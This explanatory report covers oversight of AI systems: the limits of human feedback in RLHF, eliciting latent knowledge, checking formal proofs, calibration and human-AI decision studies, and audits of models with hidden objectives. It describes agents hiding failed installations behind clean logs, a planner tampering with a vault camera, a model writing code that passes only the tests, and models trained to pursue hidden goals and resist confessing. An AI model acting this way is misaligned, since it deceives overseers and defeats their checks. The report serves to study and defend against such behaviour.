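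The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since human evaluators also work with limited information. But their evaluators had the full story, so the study still shows that a model trained to sound right can fool people who have little time to check. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how far this experiment shows that standard training leads models to do so.

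### What feedback leaves open

Part of the trouble in the installation example is that standard RLHF treats the person's judgment of a log as a judgment of what really happened. Suppose the developer instead knows exactly what the person believes after each log, and looks for values that would explain the person's choices under those beliefs. The choices still reveal only the average value of a clean log:

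| | Success with a clean log | Hidden failure | Average under the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's real values | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Other values that fit | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +1 | 0 |

A person with the values in the second row would make the same choices, but an agent trained on those values would try to fail without leaving a trace. Lang and colleagues prove that two value functions produce the same feedback if and only if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the person's belief for every possible observation. They call the set of such differences the ambiguity. More comparisons don't reduce it, because the person's values can't be identified from the feedback.

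The ambiguity can vanish if the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, and the same steps occur in other sequences that the person sees clearly. In another example, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on, without leaving a message in the log. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent installed both or that it stopped early. The developer can work out the value of stopping early from other logs whose meaning is certain, then use the person's rating of the unclear log and the probabilities behind that rating to calculate the value of installing NumPy without a message. Similarly, if other evidence showed that a hidden failure was worth 0, the average of 0.8 would imply that a success was worth 1.

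The ambiguity remains in the original example with hidden errors because a successful second installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors. Feedback therefore can't show how the person values each case. An agent could learn that success is worth far more with the command than without it, and would then always use the command.

### Modeling what the evaluator believes

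Lang and colleagues tested training that takes the person's beliefs into account, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of the four settings, while the adapted version found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent still hid its errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck. In one of their mathematical examples, some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does.

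If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's account of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But nobody can list the probability that a real evaluator assigns to every possible sequence of events on a computer, and evaluators don't think in those terms anyway.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The person gives each feature a weight and rates an output by adding up the weights of the features they believe it has. The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the feature combinations the person believes they have seen can produce every combination that can really occur.

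Suppose an evaluator rates several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the evaluator notices no flaws in any program, the ratings fit an evaluator who likes flaws as well as one who dislikes them. Adding a program with an obvious flaw can settle which is true. If the evaluator gives 3 to the valid program with the missed flaw and −2 to a similar program with an obvious one, the flaw's weight must be −5, so the first program should also have received −2. The evaluator never has to notice the missed flaw, but the developer has to know that it exists and that the evaluator overlooked it.

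Knowledge about the person's values can also replace missing observations, much as the one-box assumption reduced the number of queries the auditor needed. For example, if the developer knows that one feature's weight is always the opposite of another's, they need to learn only one of the two.

Even a list of the features an evaluator cares about is hard to get. Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a different set of features if it can express all the values and ratings that the evaluator's own features can. They suggest taking these features from the internal state of a large AI model, but haven't tested the idea. A broader set is more likely to include what matters to the evaluator, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own set.

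Another option is to combine many cheap ratings based on partial observations with a few expensive ones from evaluators who saw everything. This helps only where someone can see everything.

### When the learner lacks the missing fact

An evaluator may also respond to something that the learning system never receives. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated preferences from a formula, the true reward, that depended partly on what happened to the food. They then fitted a reward model to those preferences and trained the robot on that model.

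| What trained the robot | Successful feeding |
|---|---|
| Reward model that received every relevant feature | 97.3% |
| Reward model without information about the food | 4% |
| True reward, with the same limited information for the robot | 99% |

The last row shows that the robot could feed the patient without information about the food, as long as its reward accounted for the food. The reward model failed because it had to fit preferences about food using other features. It gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and relied on a joint angle and movements unrelated to the true reward. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the patient's mouth while spilling the food.

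A bank could make the same mistake if it trained a model on its loan officers' preferences. If officers favor applicants who show a signed job contract, and the model never receives the contract, it may learn to favor something that often goes with having a contract, such as a certain age or address.

Giving the reward model every relevant feature does not guarantee success either. In another test of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues trained the reward model on more than 52,000 comparisons, and it predicted 97.6% of new preferences correctly. But the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to reward moving it further in that direction. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head. Checking the reward model against more preferences of the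 same kind would not have revealed the problem.

### Asking the system what the evaluator can't see

If the agent's internal state contains the fact that an installation failed, the simplest way to find out would be to ask the agent. A reasoning trace may reveal such a fact, but the evaluator can't rely on it to do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a system to report what it has worked out about things that people can't check.

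Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that protects a diamond. One part of an AI system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a picture of the diamond. To predict the video correctly when a plan tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge because it affects the prediction but doesn't appear in the video.

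"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

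| Case | Is the diamond there? | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates them, and people can't use it for training because they would give the wrong answer. If they included it anyway, their wrong answer would favor the human simulator, which predicts what people say. A system that relied on the human simulator would again have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

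Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would more naturally produce the translator than the human simulator, since the predictor already represents what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. A developer who only needs a method that usually works might accept some of the proposals they reject.

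Adding more cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it might not stop a sufficiently capable system, and that it is dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

Translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's may also be difficult. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning to do this as the core difficulty. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor might record only what is at each point in space. That translation is simple, but others could be so complicated that imitating a person would be easier than translating.

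One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator needs only the video and the plan. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without being any more truthful.

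Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat it as a question of honesty, meaning whether an AI system accurately reports its beliefs about things hidden from the person asking. They reach the negative conclusion given in their title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

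## Checking and reusing an answer without knowing how it was reached

An evaluator who can check an answer directly doesn't need the system to report how it reached that answer. Suppose an AI system searches a list of a million whole numbers for three that add up to zero, and names three. Anyone can add them up. An evaluator can't directly check a bank's estimate that an applicant has a 12% chance of failing to repay. The main reason to believe it is that similar estimates have proved right in the past.

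| Answer | What a person can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Each step follows from earlier ones | Whether the statement proved is the one people wanted |
| Program with tests | The outputs for the tested inputs | The outputs for all other inputs |
| Quotation with its source | The source contains the words | Whether the source is right, and whether the rest of it agrees |
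| Risk score, forecast or diagnosis | How earlier answers of this kind turned out | Whether this case resembles the earlier ones |

### A proof that a model found

The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method sorts the *n* numbers and then, for each one, looks for two others that cancel it out. It starts with one marker at the smallest number and another at the largest. If the three numbers add up to less than zero, the lower marker moves up, and if they add up to more, the upper marker moves down. This takes about *n* steps for each number, or *n*² in all. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

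Many researchers believed that no method could lower these exponents. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a note from about two years earlier that gives reasons for this belief. One reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. The note's author considered this worth mentioning but not mathematical evidence.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved the conjectures that no algorithm solves 3SUM in truly subquadratic time or all-pairs shortest paths in truly subcubic time. Its algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths. An internal Anthropic model discovered the main algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard.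 The model instead found a fast way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

The new algorithm solves a problem to which researchers had already reduced both 3SUM and shortest paths. The problem can be described with two groups of *n* people, a much smaller number of languages, and a list of pairs with one person from each group. The task is to find which listed pairs share a language. One could check the listed pairs one at a time, or use fast matrix multiplication to count the shared languages of all *n*² possible pairs. The model's algorithm starts from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the work into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm skips every piece that no listed pair needs, and the difficult part of the proof is showing that it skips enough pieces.

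Readers can follow that proof without knowing why the model tried this approach. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it, replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and strengthened the algorithm to also answer questions about pairs not listed in advance. An Anthropic model then wrote out the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

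Some ways of reusing the result require knowing only what it states. Researchers already knew that a faster method for shortest paths would give a faster way to compare tree-shaped data, such as RNA structures, so that now follows however the method works. Other uses require understanding the method. Nobody knows how to turn an algorithm for 3SUM into one for 3XOR, a variant in which three strings of bits have to cancel out, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams could see that the same approach works there too. They could also see that the number of languages can't exceed about *n*^0.12, because of the arithmetic identity the algorithm relies on.

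Another result from the same month is harder to reuse in this second sense. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The proof has a Lean version, but the website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematicians can build on the result, but they can adapt the method only as far as someone understands it.

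### What a check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean might cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

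People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, since it can have a correct proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it did.

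Reading the statement alone can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its formal version depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the theorem's exceptional cases, and it describes the existence of a proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, carries a warning that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

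Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean that Claude wrote in 11 days. When the person who wrote the Xena post tried to check it, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The Lean code for 3SUM covers 3SUM and shortest paths only for whole numbers, so readers have to rely on the written proof for real numbers. A theorem can also be correct and well stated without being what someone needs. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², and these formulas leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The result matters to theorists, but the old method is still the better choice for an engineer who wants a faster program.

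Passing tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct than a proof is. A program that calculates monthly loan payments might pass tests at interest rates of 3%, 5% and 8%, then divide by zero when someone enters an interest-free loan. Tests are weaker still when the program's author can anticipate them. For example, a model trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write faulty programs that passed evaluators' simple tests.

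An accurate quotation can also be misleading. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares two systems that highlight text to support an answer. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says so, which settles the question. The other classifies a movie review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer is impressed by the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the movie terrible. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

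### Calibration

Calibration, the match between a model's estimates and actual outcomes, means that for every estimate *p* the model gives,

P(*Y* = 1 | estimate = *p*) = *p*

where *Y* = 1 means, for example, that the borrower failed to repay. A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 borrowers default, and two models make these estimates:

| Model | Estimate | Borrowers | Defaults |
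|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | 2% | 900 | 18 |
| B | 32% | 100 | 32 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. But with the bank's 8% cut-off, Model A would have approved everyone, while Model B would have refused 100 people and prevented 32 of the 50 defaults.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so it can't show whether an estimate was right for one person. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications. The model predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By one common definition, a loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished the two beforehand. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether the model was more likely than the officer to be right, given what the officer knew at the time.

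### When a track record carries over

A model can lose its calibration without changing at all. Suppose the bank's form doesn't ask whether applicants are self-employed. Among past borrowers with an estimate of 5%, 90% had salaried jobs and defaulted at a rate of 4%, while the other 10% were self-employed and defaulted at a rate of 14%. The model was calibrated, because

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

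The bank then advertises to small businesses, and self-employed people come to make up half of the borrowers with this estimate. Their average default rate is now

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 14% = 9%

which is above the bank's cut-off. The estimate was always too low for self-employed people, but there were too few of them for the average to show it.

The bank would be slow to notice that the estimates were too low. Out of 100 loans with an estimate of 5%, it expects 5 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 9 defaults could be bad luck. Out of 1,000 loans, it expects 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 90 defaults would be too many to blame on bad luck. But the bank has to make those loans and wait for them to end before it can count the defaults.

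A track record is a good guide to new cases if they resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Someone who doesn't know which factors matter can't tell whether the new cases are similar enough. Suppose that debt is what leads to defaults, and that the debt rule and the address rule would both have been right about every past borrower. A factory then opens nearby, and hundreds of people with few debts move to town. The debt rule would approve them, while the address rule would refuse them all. A bank using the address rule would turn away good customers, and it couldn't have foreseen this from either rule's perfect record.

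The same gap prevents a loan officer from using the record to advise the next applicant. Suppose someone owes 52% of their income but has lived at the same address for ten years. The record contains many refusals of people with similar debts, but the bank would approve this person under the address rule. The officer could query the model to settle the matter, but it takes in forty facts, and the officer has to know which ones to vary. A list of feature attributions may not even show whether changing a fact would raise or lower the estimate.

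### Explanations that help people check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of an AI system's answer improves a person's decision only as far as it lets them verify the answer. In their clearest example, people have to decide whether a maze has a way out. An AI system that answers "yes" can draw its path, and a person can trace that path much faster than they could solve the maze. Tracing the path can confirm the answer but not disprove it, because even if the path goes through a wall, another one might exist.

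Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation allows this kind of check matters more than whether it is faithful. The path through the maze is just as useful if the system found the answer some other way and drew the path afterward.

An inaccurate system can also be helpful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person can sort 80% of a set of pictures into the right categories and an AI system can sort 10%, but the person can always recognize when the system is right. The person accepts those answers and sorts the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If the person couldn't check the answers, it would be best to ignore the system.

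Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from experiments in which an AI system advised people and explained its advice. They looked for cases where people with AI advice did better than either the people or the AI alone.

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Better than either alone | Also better than either alone without the explanation | Not better than either alone |
|---|---|---|---|
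| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The failures included a lending task in which people saw how important each feature was to the prediction. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld proposed their theory to make sense of results other researchers had already published, and they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. A stronger test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

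### How much people gain from AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

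| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI vs. people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI vs. the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
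| Same, for creating something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

So AI advice helped people, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was better at the task, would have done better alone. In one study that used the same procedure for different tasks, the result differed by task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 90%. People who can't tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell when the AI is wrong about it, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know better when to trust their own judgment.

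Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average. This is what we would expect if Fok and Weld are right, because most explanations in such experiments don't let people verify anything. Fok and Weld also cite studies in which merely seeing an explanation made people trust the AI more, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was. This looks like an improvement when the AI is usually right and people are not, but it makes people accept more of the AI's mistakes. The results behind that average varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and all the experiments predate today's language models, which can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer.

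Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and interpreted them more optimistically. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out whether they were right, so they could not learn when the AI's advice or explanations were reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were given the correct answers.

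| What participants received | Results | Effect vs. the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and correct answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how much to rely on the AI. An explanation that doesn't let people verify a single answer may still become useful after many cases, if they learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no study in the set randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The estimate for studies with both explanations and feedback comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

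This kind of feedback is also scarcest where people need it most. A loan officer may wait years to learn the correct answer, which a participant in an experiment can learn within seconds. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

Organizations can avoid part of the problem by combining independent judgments instead of asking a person to accept or reject the AI's. If three doctors are each right about 80% of patients, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models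 made systematically different errors. A hospital could benefit from this without knowing how any of the models reached a diagnosis, but it would need cases with known diagnoses to check whether the errors differ among its own patients.

### Lessons from a chess program's internal state

In chess, people can check a program's moves by playing on, and they have long been able to ask strong programs for the best move in any position. But a player who knows the best move in one position may still not know what to do in the next. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts that players could reuse across positions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person.

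AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and some that it rated worse, then recorded the network's intermediate values at each step. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of those values, and looked for a direction *v* that separated the preferred continuation from the worse ones:

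minimize ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the intermediate values at step *t* in the preferred and worse continuations. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small favors directions that involve few of the network's units.

This produces many directions, and most might be meaningless or already familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues kept only directions that were teachable and new. A direction was teachable if another AI program with no knowledge of the concept improved after seeing positions that illustrated it. Positions chosen with a random direction would not have this effect. A direction was new if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. To look for such information, they compared the network's intermediate values for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those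 for positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the values from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions.

Schut and colleagues then worked with four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions. The players tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again. The researchers report that the players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example, most players would use a rook to press an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

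The study compared four players before and after they saw the examples, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Chess also suits this approach unusually well, because experts can learn an idea from examples even if nobody can put it into words. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, not the directions or the network's intermediate values. Anyone could have copied those moves from AlphaZero's games, but Schut and colleagues used the internal state to work out which positions were examples of the same idea.

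## What access to the internals adds

The chess researchers found something useful in AlphaZero's internal state, but an auditor with white-box access to the bank's model may not. A tool can read the internal state correctly and still add nothing to what the auditor could have worked out from the model's answers.

### A limit on the gain in accuracy

Zhong and colleagues, who trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, prove a limit on how much an internal reading can help someone predict a model's decisions. Suppose an auditor has some of the model's past answers *D* and its own explanation *V*, and wants to predict its yes-or-no decision *Y* on a new application *X*. A tool then supplies a reading *W* of the internal state. The auditor's best possible accuracy rises by at most

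√( ½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) measures, in nats, how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the answers, the explanation and the new application. A decision equally likely to go either way has ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. A reading that removes 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points, and one that removes 0.0002 nats can raise it by at most 1 point.

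Suppose the past answers leave the auditor with a 50% chance that the bank approves the new application. The reading raises that chance to 60% half the time and lowers it to 40% the other half. The auditor can then predict the more likely decision and be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The reading removes almost exactly 0.02 nats of uncertainty, so the auditor's accuracy improves by nearly as much as the limit allows.

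If the auditor instead starts with an 80% chance of approval, and the reading moves it to 90% or 70%, the auditor predicts approval either way, so accuracy stays at 80%. Yet the reading removes about 0.03 nats of uncertainty, and the limit would allow a gain of almost 13 points.

The proof generalizes this example. The best predictor always picks the likelier decision, so accuracy can't rise by more than the average distance the reading moves the probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence is the mutual information.

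If the model's explanation states its rule completely and correctly, the auditor can already predict the decision on a new application with certainty, and reading the internals cannot improve the prediction. The same is true if the auditor can submit the application. But the limit assumes that the auditor makes the best possible use of the evidence. An auditor who uses the answers poorly can gain more from an internal tool than the formula allows, because the tool may repeat what the answers already contained in a form that is easier to use. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder and designed their experiment to control for it.

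### Honest, false and missing explanations

The researchers trained the models in three groups of 240. The first group learned only to make decisions. The second also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging is off". The third learned to make the right decision but justify it with a different rule, which used none of the same facts as the real one. To get an explanation, they gave the model its own decision followed by "because" and let it finish the sentence.

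The auditors were language models that saw ten of a model's decisions and at most one other source of information, then predicted 90 others.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attributions | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
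| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any internal tool when its explanations were true, but 1.9 points worse than relying on the ten decisions alone when they were false. That drop is within the margin of error, which is about 2.3 points for each figure, but two other measurements also suggest that the false explanations misled auditors. Auditors who read them named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. They also scored 56% on identifying the right facts, compared with 64% for auditors who saw only the decisions.

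The two gradient-based methods helped in every group, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and relevance patching added 6.4 points for the models with true explanations. Asking the model gave 73% to 82% depending on whether its explanations were true, which an auditor usually doesn't know. Relevance patching gave about 79% in all three groups.

Most of the other internal methods added little. The logit lens translates a layer's intermediate values into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Circuit tracing follows how one internal feature influences another. Neither these two methods nor the sparse autoencoders improved on the ten decisions alone by more than half a point in any group.

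Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 of the models that decided whether to buy a car. Each tool scored facts such as the car's brand and color, and the researchers measured what the scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% from plain gradients, and 2% from the logit lens. Which fact was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. A high logit lens score for color was therefore weak evidence that color affected the decision, because the model represents a car's color whether or not it uses that information.

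The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor. It tested 78 versions, including many that used sparse autoencoders or other internal signals. The best improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

The test conditions were simple. The models had 2 billion parameters, and each followed an artificial rule about ten clearly labeled facts. The auditor couldn't choose which cases to see. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle under such favorable conditions are unlikely to solve harder problems. That seems right for identifying which known facts a model uses. But an auditor may instead need to discover something that nobody thought to list, and a tool could be good at that even if it fails to identify which known facts matter.

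### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this exercise and reports that the replicated model also withstands attempts to expose it through prompts alone.

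*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. One technique was to look at which sparse autoencoder features were active. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and the exercise can't be repeated with the same people because they now know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an auditing exercise as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, an internal reading suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic found that the interpretability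 tools and the training data search were key to success, though the search requires access to the data rather than to the internal state. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same exercise, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with documents describing it or with sample conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent chatted with a model, used one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

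With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most effective tools needed no access to the internal state. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and differed in what they had the audited model do:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continue an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

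Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool adds a pattern associated with honesty to the model's intermediate values as it writes. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

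In individual cases, an internal tool could help a lot without being the only method that worked. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's intermediate values. It also succeeded in 15 runs without internal access, using the helper model and a tool that began the model's answers. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but having the model write the user's next message exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In those messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on the clue.

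Even a correct reading of the internals did not always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Zhong and colleagues object that audits like these don't limit the number of ordinary queries, and that auditors can often get hidden information out of the model by prompting alone. Their own experiment limits the auditor to ten decisions, which gives internal tools a better chance to help. With that limit, gradients added a few points. In *AuditBench*, where the agent could ask whatever it liked, better questions helped more than access to the internals. The information limit would also lead us to expect this,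 since good questions leave less for an internal reading to add.

Sparse autoencoders helped auditors search for the hidden objective but did not help them find the decision rules. This is probably because the autoencoders identify what a model is representing. Finding bottled water in the internal state is a clue if nobody has mentioned it. In the car models, all ten facts were in the prompt, and the auditor had to find out which of them changed the decision.

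### Behaviors that nobody planted

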